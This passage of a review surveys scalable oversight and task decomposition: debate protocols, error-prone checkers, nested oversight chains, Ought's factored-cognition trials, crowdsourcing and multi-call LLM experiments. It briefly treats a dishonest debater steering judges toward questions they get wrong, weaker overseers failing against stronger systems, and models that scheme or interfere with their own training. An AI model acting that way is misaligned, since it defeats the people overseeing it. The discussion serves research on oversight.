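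When Alice says that *k* subclaims are true and her conclusion needs at least *m*, a false conclusion means that at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the *k* are false. Bob therefore picks a false one with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*, where

*ρ* = *k*/(*k* − *m* + 1)

A single *d*-level debate exposes the falsehood with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. The table applies this bound to three levels with 99 subclaims under each claim, or 970,299 pieces at the bottom.

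| Alice's argument at each level | *ρ* | Debates needed for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 are true, and all must be | 99 | 2.9 million |
| 50 of 99 are true, and 50 must be | 50 | 374,000 |
| 66 of 99 are true, and 50 must be | 3.9 | 174 |
| All 99 are true, and 50 must be | 2.0 | 22 |

Random sampling thus works well when a conclusion has more evidence than it needs, but it saves nothing when every step in a chain is essential. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to its questions without access to how they reach them.

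The theorem assumes the judge is always correct. If the judge errs 1% of the time and one lost debate is enough to reject Alice, an honest Alice would be rejected 83% of the time over 174 debates. Counting her losses would work better. In 1,000 debates, she would lose about 10 on average if honest and at least about 27 if dishonest, so rejecting her after 17 losses would give the wrong verdict less than 3% of the time in either case. This method requires knowing the judge's error rate, and it fails if a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards questions the judge tends to get wrong.

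### Checkers who make mistakes

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the checker's errors in their model. One person questions one AI system, with no opponent to help the person. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also studies a single system, on the grounds that it may be unrealistic to expect two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, as debate requires.

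In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser tests randomly chosen requirements. One failure is enough to reject the schedule. Each passed test counts as evidence, but for less if the organiser sometimes makes mistakes. If a correct test passes a bad schedule with probability *q*, and the organiser carries out a test correctly with probability *c*, a bad schedule passes with a probability of at most

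1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Suppose a bad schedule breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, so *q* is 0.9, and the organiser is right 99% of the time. A schedule must then pass 29 tests to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. But a good schedule must also pass all 29, and in the model its chance of doing so could be as low as 75%. If the organiser is right 95% of the time, 31 tests are needed and that chance could fall to 20%. If each test instead has a 50% chance of exposing a bad schedule, five tests are enough with the 99% organiser, and a good schedule passes them all at least 95% of the time.

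Splitting one difficult check into several easy ones can therefore help, but only if the easy ones are reliable enough. If a person gets one large check right 80% of the time, five smaller checks that must all go right are an improvement only if each is right more than 95.6% of the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five small checks of a matrix multiplication meet their reliability targets, but redoing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. The example uses assumed figures for how demanding each check is, and their experiments tested only AI models, so neither shows how reliable people would be.

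### Chains of overseers

The same trade-off arises when AI systems oversee each other. In nested oversight, people oversee a slightly stronger model, which helps to oversee a stronger one, and so on. Adding steps narrows the gap in ability at each step but creates more points where oversight can fail.

Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in Elo score, a skill rating best known from chess. In all four games, success became less likely as the overseen system grew stronger.

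Whether extra steps help depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as the gap narrows. Suppose that overseeing a system across the whole gap succeeds 60% of the time, and that every link in a longer chain must hold. If halving the gap halves the failure rate, two steps succeed 64% of the time, and adding more steps never raises the success rate above 67%. If halving the gap cuts the failure rate to a quarter, two steps succeed 81% of the time and ten steps 96%. But if each link also has a 2% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the gap, such as a misunderstood instruction, ten steps succeed only 78% of the time. The best chain then has about five steps and succeeds 83% of the time.

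### Evidence that shares its mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any existing protocol can handle the question of whether a new AI system is safe. They consider research done increasingly by AI agents, where people have to combine many findings into one probability that the next model is not scheming. People may not discover a mistake until the model is in use, which could be too late.

One objection is that some pieces still need difficult judgements. For example, researchers sometimes deliberately train a model to misbehave in order to study it. Someone then has to decide how much an experiment on that model reveals about a different, more capable one. A wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment.

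Bowkis and colleagues' condition for decomposition to help is that each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but this is not always enough. For example, a person might judge the whole question correctly 70% of the time and each of ten pieces correctly 95% of the time. If all ten judgements have to be right and their errors are independent, the combined answer is right only about 60% of the time. To beat 70%, the person would need to judge each piece correctly more than 96.5% of the time. Lower accuracy is enough if the conclusion still holds when a few judgements are wrong.

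Their other objection is about recombining the pieces. In a debate about a deductive argument, the conclusion follows if the steps are right, but in a safety assessment each piece yields a probability, and the uncertainties are correlated. This can matter a great deal, as with the ten papers on scheming described earlier, which all rest on one theory of how models behave.

Suppose that in this example the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is favourable 90% of the time if the model is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the papers are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to 0.0004%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case each paper is favourable 90% of the time even for a scheming model. The same ten results then leave a 2.4% chance, about 6,000 times higher. A hundred more papers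 based on the theory would not reduce it further.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such connections. AI agents share training data and other features, human reviewers share biases, and researchers share methods and assumptions. Some connections are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others don't show up when papers are compared in pairs. If two coins are tossed and a third is set to heads when they match and to tails otherwise, any two of the three look independent, but together they determine the third. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the results that rely on the assumption that models can't do this may become invalid at once.

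An aggregator could rely on a few key papers to keep the connections manageable, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could instead run a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. Another agent would test the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them alone. Bowkis and colleagues also point to diagrams that safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

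Prover-estimator debate can represent some of these connections, because the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims as well as individual ones. Stability also limits the damage from shared errors. In the drug example, if each study has a 5% chance of being overturned, the majority has at most a 20% chance, however the errors are connected. But a safety assessment needs an estimate, and this is only an upper limit. The amount of computation in the protocol's guarantee also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim considered at once, which for ten papers is a factor of over a billion.

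## Experiments with people who each see part of a problem

The proposals for supervising AI assume that people can divide a hard question into pieces and judge each piece reliably. Ought, the non-profit that introduced factored cognition, tested this assumption with human participants in small, exploratory trials between 2018 and 2020. Other researchers had already hired crowds of online workers to write articles and summarise films by splitting the work into pieces. Psychologists have studied how groups perform when each member holds different facts since about 1950.

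### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought asked whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. In both cases, the expert argued for the claim using short quotations from the review. A second reader of the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

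The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the expert added subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations, while others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely it was if all the subclaims were true. Every judge gave a probability. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, which amounts to serial approval with different people at each stage.

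Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 51 arguments, and its main analysis covers the 49 in which at least four different people judged every step. Of these, 24 had true conclusions and 25 had false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total, or about four each. The write-up doesn't give the total number of participants.

People could not guess the answers from the claims alone. At depth 0, the median judgement was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. Any success at depths 1 and 2 therefore came from the arguments. The table shows results after Ought tuned the passing rule separately for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. The first two rows include all 51 arguments.

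| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

At depth 2, judges who saw only single steps stopped all but one of the false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones, which is the usual drawback of serial approval. The results don't show that the extra layer helped, because the difference between 65% and 69% is only about two verdicts. Some depth-2 judges could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

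### Disagreement between judges

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the verdicts depended heavily on how Ought pooled their answers. Its rule specified which percentile of the judgements counted as the step's score, from the most sceptical to the most trusting, and how high that score had to be for the step to pass. If the 25th percentile counts, for example, a step judged at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% scores 17.5%. Ought reported three combinations of these two settings for the depth-2 arguments.

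| Judgement that counts | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (almost the lowest) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The most successful rules let a single sceptic reject an argument. This probably worked because participants tended to believe what they read, and the average judgement on a step was usually above 50% even when the claim was false. A majority vote does badly in such cases, for the reason given in Condorcet's theorem. But Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, and only a few combinations performed well, so the 69% figure is probably higher than a rule fixed in advance would achieve.

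Under the middle rule, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Ought examined each of these mistakes. For eight of the nine false claims, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim connected the excitement to the politics, but the judges didn't see the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

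Another false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as a comment on immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, such as one character being a college graduate, but they were scattered across about 5,000 characters of text and wouldn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. The judges reasoned soundly from what they saw, and adding more judges would not have helped because each would have lacked the same context.

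In eight of the 12 cases where a true claim was rejected, the expert who wrote the argument contributed substantially by making mistakes, such as an ambiguous claim or an overly specific subclaim. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review spent a paragraph describing the small humiliations that a character, Ruth, suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence says so.

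The weakest-link rule makes this problem worse. If each step of a sound argument passes 85% of the time, independently of the others, an argument with 4.2 steps passes only about half the time, which matches the middle row of the table. A depth-5 tree, which Ought hoped to try eventually, could have dozens of steps. Unless the judges became much more consistent, or arguments could pass despite a few failed steps, almost every argument of that depth would be rejected.

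The material was also favourable, because Ought employees wrote both the claims and the arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Results for such claims are weak evidence about questions that people need answered, which may not divide into four short steps.

### Questioning experts who may lie

Ought had tried a more ambitious design the year before, described in its *What we do and why* (2019). A judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding between them.

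Each question started a new contest, in which another judge with the same reading limit had to choose between the two experts' answers. This continued until a judge could decide without asking another question. Neither expert could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from, so a judge could rely on any quoted passage.

Ought had not managed to show that this worked reliably. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the judge at the top still had no answer. Such growth is hard to avoid, since three rounds would produce 258 subquestions if every judge used all six questions. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest, as debate does to save work.

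Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge as participants played, but many of the tactics they invented suited only the rules of the game or the style of music reviews. A more general tactic was to ask both experts which procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and then follow it. Another was to have each expert set out a complete argument in a standard format before judging began, much as the 2020 study later did. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategies full time. Skilled participants also occasionally made mistakes, so Ought began giving the same piece to several people and taking a vote.

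In late 2018, before the 2019 trials that divided up the checking of answers, Ought tried dividing up the work of producing them. It used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided this way, so the teams finished only a few.

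The time limit caused some of the difficulty, because it made people frantic. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much text each person could read and write. It thought the participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, but hesitated to conclude even that from about 50 hours of work, some of which the participants had spent discussing strategy.

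### Ten minutes each on the same program

Ought also tried a looser arrangement in which nobody had to divide the question in advance. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a game where each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone new. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks final answers. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

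The trials, which Wentworth cited as evidence against HCH, are weak evidence about how well relays can work. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle, and the relays averaged only about 70 minutes per puzzle. Some players could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and most players had too few turns to develop a way of working together.

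Individual relays show more clearly what went wrong. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, players spent their full ten minutes reading the problem and the notes.

Suppose each turn adds one minute of notes for every later player to read. The first player then has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine, and the eleventh has none. The relay stops after 55 minutes of new work, however many players join. Players can avoid this by using some turns to shorten the notes, and on one puzzle several of them tidied the document and wrote out next steps. But Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to maximize their own progress and began preparing for the next player.

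The same player made the most progress when someone had already separated out a task that made sense by itself. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Finding a bug was much harder to separate out, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

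In the longest relay, a one-line bug survived to the end of a chain of 41 players. The program had to keep track of which digits a number had already used, and the faulty line recorded the first digit as unused. The website showed players that their final answer was wrong but not which line caused the error, and ten minutes was too short to search a large program that strangers had written. Ought listed writing separate tests for each part of the solution among the strategies that seemed to help. Such a test might have caught the bug within a turn or two.

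Better notes do not always help. Goldhaber and Evans mention research on how people pass on techniques for using a tool when they can say only a little to the next person. Passing on a theory of why a technique worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person then experimented less.

Ought's trials were all much smaller than the theory of factored cognition assumes. HCH could use thousands of workers on a question that took these teams a few dozen turns, so the trials can't show what a very large tree would achieve. They do show that ordinary participants don't discover good ways to divide a question just by trying, which is a problem for proposals that need people to demonstrate good divisions to a model. Ought later turned to language models and in 2022 released a tutorial and a programming library for combining many model calls into one answer.

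### Pieces that can be joined end to end

Crowdsourcing researchers had more success with work that divides naturally. Around 2011, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system that split tasks among online workers. To produce a short article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each found one fact for a section, and another group turned the facts into paragraphs. The system then placed the paragraphs one after another. An average article took 36 small tasks and cost $3.26.

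The researchers produced five articles this way and paid eight other workers about $3 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen raters scored each article on a five-point scale. The divided articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75, and a Wikipedia entry in simple English scored 3.95. The divided articles also varied less in quality. The comparison is small, and equal pay favours the group, because a worker who receives $3 for a whole article has little reason to put much effort into it. For the same pay, individuals wrote only about 60% as many words as the group.

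Outlining, the only task that nobody duplicated, caused the most trouble. A single worker wrote each outline, and one bad outline damaged everything that followed. In a separate trial, the researchers gave workers three outlines each and asked them to combine the best parts. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the combined outline to an original one 61% of the time. This fits Patacconi's conclusion that the first division of a task deserves the most care.

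The researchers also tried to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper story. The paper reported that social influence helps determine which songs become popular, and that this makes success hard to predict. Workers produced 16 opening paragraphs, some of them good. None mentioned the unpredictability, which the paper's lead author considered important. The author added that many professional reporters had missed it too. A journalist thought it might matter less to general readers.

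A later system from the same university, the Knowledge Accelerator, had non-experts compile answers to practical questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain or which day trips to take from Barcelona. Paid reviewers rated the resulting articles significantly higher than comparable web pages, including some by well-known experts, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2016). Questions like these suit the method because a tip about drains can be useful on its own, and readers can ignore a bad one.

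*Break It Down* (2015), by Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, compared large arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks cut into small pieces. Dividing even these simple tasks made them take longer overall, but it produced better results and may have made the work more resilient to interruptions. For example, comparing two photographs at a time is easier than ranking a large set, and a person can stop after any pair. For all three kinds of task, the researchers knew in advance how to divide the work and recombine it.

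### Giving workers a summary of the whole

Some judgements about one part of a work depend on the rest of it. A reader who sees one page of a detective story can't tell whether a detail on it will matter at the end. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tried to solve this problem by having workers build up a summary of the whole and then use it to judge the parts.

The experiment used a 4,193-word story, cut into 29 pieces, and a 104-minute film, cut into 30. The task was to rate how important each piece was. In the story, two police officers touch the same man during a fire. One says he was cold and already dead, and the other says he was still warm. They disagree because their hands were at different temperatures: one had just been handling snow, and the other had been feeling along a hot wall. This makes a passage in which an officer puts snow on a burning man crucial, but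 nothing in the passage itself shows why.

The method has an upward and a downward phase. In the upward phase, each worker summarises a few neighbouring pieces. Other workers vote for the best of four summaries, combine it with summaries of nearby sections, and repeat this until one summary covers everything. In the downward phase, workers start from the overall summary and rate the importance of each major section, then of the parts within it, and finally of the original pieces.

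People use rating scales differently, and they tend to overrate whatever they have just studied. Verroios and Bernstein therefore limited each part's score to that of the section containing it. If a section scores 0.5 and a worker rates its three parts 3, 3 and 6, the parts receive 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. This keeps a dramatic scene in a minor subplot from ranking too high. But if workers near the top undervalue a section, every scene in it scores too low, and workers further down can't correct this.

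Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with rankings by four experienced freelancers who had read the story or watched the film. Workers who saw only four consecutive pieces did badly. For lists of up to eight important scenes from the film, the context tree matched the freelancers' choices three to four times as often as those workers did, and it performed nearly as well as workers who had watched the whole film. The gain was smaller for the story, where the tree matched the freelancers' choices about 50% more often for lists of up to 11 pieces.

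To test whether the overall summary was enough by itself, another group rated the pieces with only that summary as context. For the story, this group did almost as well as the full tree, because a short summary could mention nearly every important event. For the film, it did much worse, because the summary left out too many details that the intermediate levels had preserved.

The context tree cost $210 for the film, compared with $60 for isolated ratings and $80 for ratings by workers who watched everything. Verroios and Bernstein estimated that a context tree generally costs about three times as much as isolated ratings. For a film of ordinary length, paying people to watch it is cheaper and at least as accurate. The context tree has an advantage when the material is too long for anyone to take in, such as a very long television series, but the experiment had to use material short enough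 for freelancers to check.

They also ran a more ambitious experiment with a puzzle of 462,400 words arranged in a grid. Lines of related words, such as animals, formed letters and numbers, and sequences of those symbols formed a picture of a tennis player. When workers first built the picture from the bottom up, much of the player's racket and torso was lost, because workers at the bottom missed some word sequences and those at the next level had to work with incomplete symbols. Workers then went back down with the rough picture in mind and marked which symbols mattered, and the missing parts became much clearer. This was a single demonstration with no comparison group, but the downward pass partly repaired the errors that had accumulated on the way up. A tree that only passes answers upwards, like the one in Ought's 2020 study, gives workers no chance to make such repairs.

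### When the plan has to change

Workers in these systems had to follow a plan someone else had made, and the plans needed more revision than the finished results suggest. In the trial with the scientific paper, CrowdForge's designers first asked workers to read the whole paper and state its most important finding, which was too difficult for them. The designers changed the instructions several times before settling on showing workers only the paper's abstract, with an example of another abstract and the news story based on it. The designers could make these changes because they saw all the results, while individual workers saw only their own tasks.

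This matters more for work such as building software, where people often learn what they need only after starting. In 2017 Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine published case studies of 22 online workers in six teams, each building a web application by following a predefined workflow. The workflow helped the teams coordinate, but it often got in the way when they needed to adapt. A developer might discover that a feature was impractical after the designer had finished the design stage and left. The studies had no comparison teams without workflows, so they describe how fixed plans fail but don't show how often a flexible team would have done better.

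A fixed division saves time when the work is predictable, because nobody has to negotiate. But the person who discovers a bad division is usually working on a small piece and has no authority to change it. Ought's relay players could each rewrite the notes or abandon the current approach, but they lacked the time to understand the work well enough to use that freedom. A team that wants to correct its plan therefore needs at least one person with both the authority to change it and enough context to see that it is wrong.

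### Groups whose members know different things

In the cases so far, someone deliberately divided the material, but in many real groups the members simply arrive knowing different things. A group faces what psychologists call a hidden profile when its members' combined facts make the best choice clear but each member's own facts favour another option.

Suppose three reviewers are choosing between two safety plans. Plan A has six advantages and plan B has four, all equally important. All three reviewers know B's four advantages, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap between reviewers. If they vote, they choose B unanimously because each knows of more advantages for it, although together they know enough to see that A is better. Each has reasoned correctly, so a more careful or intelligent reviewer with the same information would make the same mistake.

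Discussion should solve the problem, but facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. If each person mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all three reviewers comes up 66% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.6 of B's four advantages and only 1.8 of A's six, so the discussion seems to confirm what everyone already thought.

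Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985, using groups of four students who chose among three candidates for student president. Groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the facts, but less than a quarter of the time when the same facts were spread among the members so that each saw a misleading selection. The groups could talk freely and had no reason to hide anything, so conflicting interests can't explain the failure.

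Many later experiments repeated the finding. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They talked much more about facts everyone already knew than about unshared ones, and groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions. These experiments arrange the facts to mislead, so they show how badly a group can do but don't measure how often ordinary groups go wrong.

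This is a reason for a divided review to collect the reviewers' evidence as well as their verdicts. In Ought's study, every judge wrote an explanation, but the pooling rule used only the probabilities. Suppose three judges had each seen one of the scattered clues that the film's activists were adults, and each clue was too weak to change that judge's answer. Averaging their answers would still have given the wrong result, but someone who read all three explanations could have put the clues together.

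### Who can talk to whom

One way to combine scattered facts is to send all the evidence to one person. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began testing such arrangements in the late 1940s. In the best-known experiment, which Harold Leavitt published in 1951, five people sat around a table with partitions between them and passed notes through slots. Each had a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on every card.

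Leavitt controlled which slots were open. In a wheel, four people could write only to a fifth person in the centre. In a circle, each could write only to the two people on either side. Any arrangement needs at least eight notes, four to bring all the information to one person and four to send the answer back. Wheel groups quickly settled on this pattern. Circle groups sent more notes and made more errors, but their members enjoyed the work more than the people on the edge of a wheel did.

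The wheel's advantage depends on the task being easy for the person in the centre. Marvin Shaw gave groups harder problems, such as multi-step arithmetic questions. In a 1964 review of this research, he found that centralised groups were usually faster on simple problems, but decentralised groups were faster in nearly every comparison on complex ones.

Shaw's main explanation was that the person in the centre becomes overloaded. Finding a common symbol takes a moment once all the cards are known. But if each member's information takes ten minutes to work through, the person at the centre of a wheel needs 40 minutes to work through the other four members' information, while members of a less centralised group can work on different parts at the same time. The experts in Garicano's model face much the same limit. The groups had only a few members and usually worked together for less than a day,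 so the experiments provide little evidence about organisations that can train their central staff or add more of them.

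## Experiments that split one task among many AI model calls

Researchers can test decomposition on a far larger scale with AI models than Ought could with volunteers. A program can make a million calls to a model in one experiment, where a call is one request and its reply. Each call starts without memory of the others, so the program can control exactly what each worker sees.

### A million steps without a mistake

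*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest success so far, a solution of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models in 2025 that had to write out a whole solution at once could usually manage five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

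Meyerson and colleagues used one call for each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy, the current disk positions and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting positions, which a program passed to the next call. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers.

To catch mistakes, the program asked for each move several times and stopped when one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and that all wrong replies agree, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If every right vote becomes a wrong one and vice versa, the wrong answer ends *k* ahead instead, and the probability of the sequence changes by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. The right answer therefore wins a step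 with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*), and wins all *s* steps with probability

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

The table applies this to the 1,048,575 moves, with each reply right 99% of the time.

| Lead needed (*k*) | Average votes per move | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
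| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three adds about one vote per move and raises the chance of a perfect run from about a third to 99%. Each further vote added to the lead would allow a task 99 times as long with the same chance of a perfect run. A simple majority of three uses about as many votes as a lead of three, but it would get one move in 3,400 wrong, or about 310 in the whole run. Waiting for a lead is more efficient because the program collects extra votes only on moves where the replies disagree.

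gpt-4.1-mini got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of success and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues chose three, and the system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and a single move that the model usually got wrong could have ruined the run. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on one move, a vote decided by a lead of three would have had a 77% chance of choosing the wrong answer, and a longer vote would have made this more likely, as in Condorcet's theorem. The average error rate could easily be one in 1,000 even if one move in a million were like this. Two separate early runs over the same 10,000 moves had no mistakes in common, which was reassuring, but one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of sampling.

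Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by having the program discard any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a whole word) and ask again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had got stuck in a loop. These replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. But when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

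This task lacked much of the difficulty of decomposition. Meyerson and colleagues defined each step in advance as one move and supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks. Each call needed very little context, because the positions of the disks contain everything that still matters about the earlier moves. A program combined the answers by counting identical ones, so this stage did not add the errors that, in theory, undermine trees of votes. A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test whether models can carry out a known plan reliably. They left the discovery of plans to future work, apart from early trials on multiplying large numbers, in which agents also proposed and voted on ways to split the problem.

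Within those limits, the small steps were essential. If each call had made 1,000 moves with the same 1% error rate per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would have had no errors. There would almost never have been two correct replies to outvote the wrong ones, and by the paper's cost formula the run would have cost about 23,000 times as much.

### Texts whose parts depend on each other

A novel is hard to split among model calls because each page doesn't summarise the pages before it. In 2021, when its models could read only a few pages at a time, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books, but many others read like lists of events. Some current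 models can read an entire novel in one call, so dividing a text is now worthwhile only if it works better than reading it all at once.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give three reasons why a divided reading can fail. "Task noise" is the loss that occurs because the answer depends on connections between pieces, so that even perfect workers and a perfect aggregator would miss something. "Model noise" comes from the workers' own mistakes, which become more common as each worker's text gets longer. "Aggregator noise" comes from combining good partial answers badly. The share of the ideal score that survives is the product of what survives each loss:

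*ρ*(system) = *ρ*(task) × *ρ*(aggregator) × *ρ*(model)

Smaller pieces reduce model noise but may increase task noise.

The workers' instructions can determine how much information is lost when a task is split. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker gets 3, 8 and 9 while another gets 5, 7 and 12. If each reports the second-smallest number in its own piece, the aggregator receives 8 and 7 and can't recover the right answer, which is 5. If each reports its two smallest numbers, the aggregator can find it. Xu and colleagues used a planning model to rewrite the workers' instructions in this way, which worked visibly better than giving every worker the original question.

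The experiments used five models and texts of 128,000 tokens, cut into pieces of between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when the task was to look up one value in a long list. It helped with finding a number of a given rank, summarising and answering questions, because the models handled the full text poorly. Splitting worked badly when the model had to identify a speaker whose name was masked in a script, because the clues were spread over the whole script and no piece contained enough of them. Letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens gave only small and inconsistent gains.

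Splitting can also let a weaker model beat a stronger one if the text is long enough. Suppose a strong model that reads everything at once makes one mistake on 50,000 tokens, four on 100,000 and 16 on 200,000, because its mistakes grow with the square of the length. If a team of weaker models makes three mistakes per 100,000 tokens at any length, the team is better on texts longer than 75,000 tokens. The crossover has to be measured, but this can take little testing. In four of six comparisons, each of one model on one task, trying each piece size on only five documents found a size with the best possible score.

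The experiments used GPT-4o and other models of its generation. Newer models read long texts more reliably, so the crossover has probably moved to longer texts. A developer who uses the 2025 piece sizes might now split documents that a model could handle whole.

### Models that choose their own cuts

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model examine a text before deciding how to divide it. The text is stored in a programming environment, and the model at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other model calls, in loops if necessary. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot make further model calls. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can also write code and make their own calls.

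The table shows scores out of 100, rounded to whole numbers, for two models on four kinds of task. The code questions concern large software projects, and the research questions require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In the labelling task, a model classifies almost every line of a text and combines the results. In the pairs task, it compares almost every line with every other.

| Task and model | Whole text in one call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
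|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, GPT-5 | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Code, Qwen3-Coder | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Research, GPT-5 | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Research, Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 46 | 45 | 68 | 69 |
| Labelling, GPT-5 | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Labelling, Qwen3-Coder | 36 | 44 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs, GPT-5 | 0 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |
| Pairs, Qwen3-Coder | 0 | 17 | 23 | 19 | 21 |

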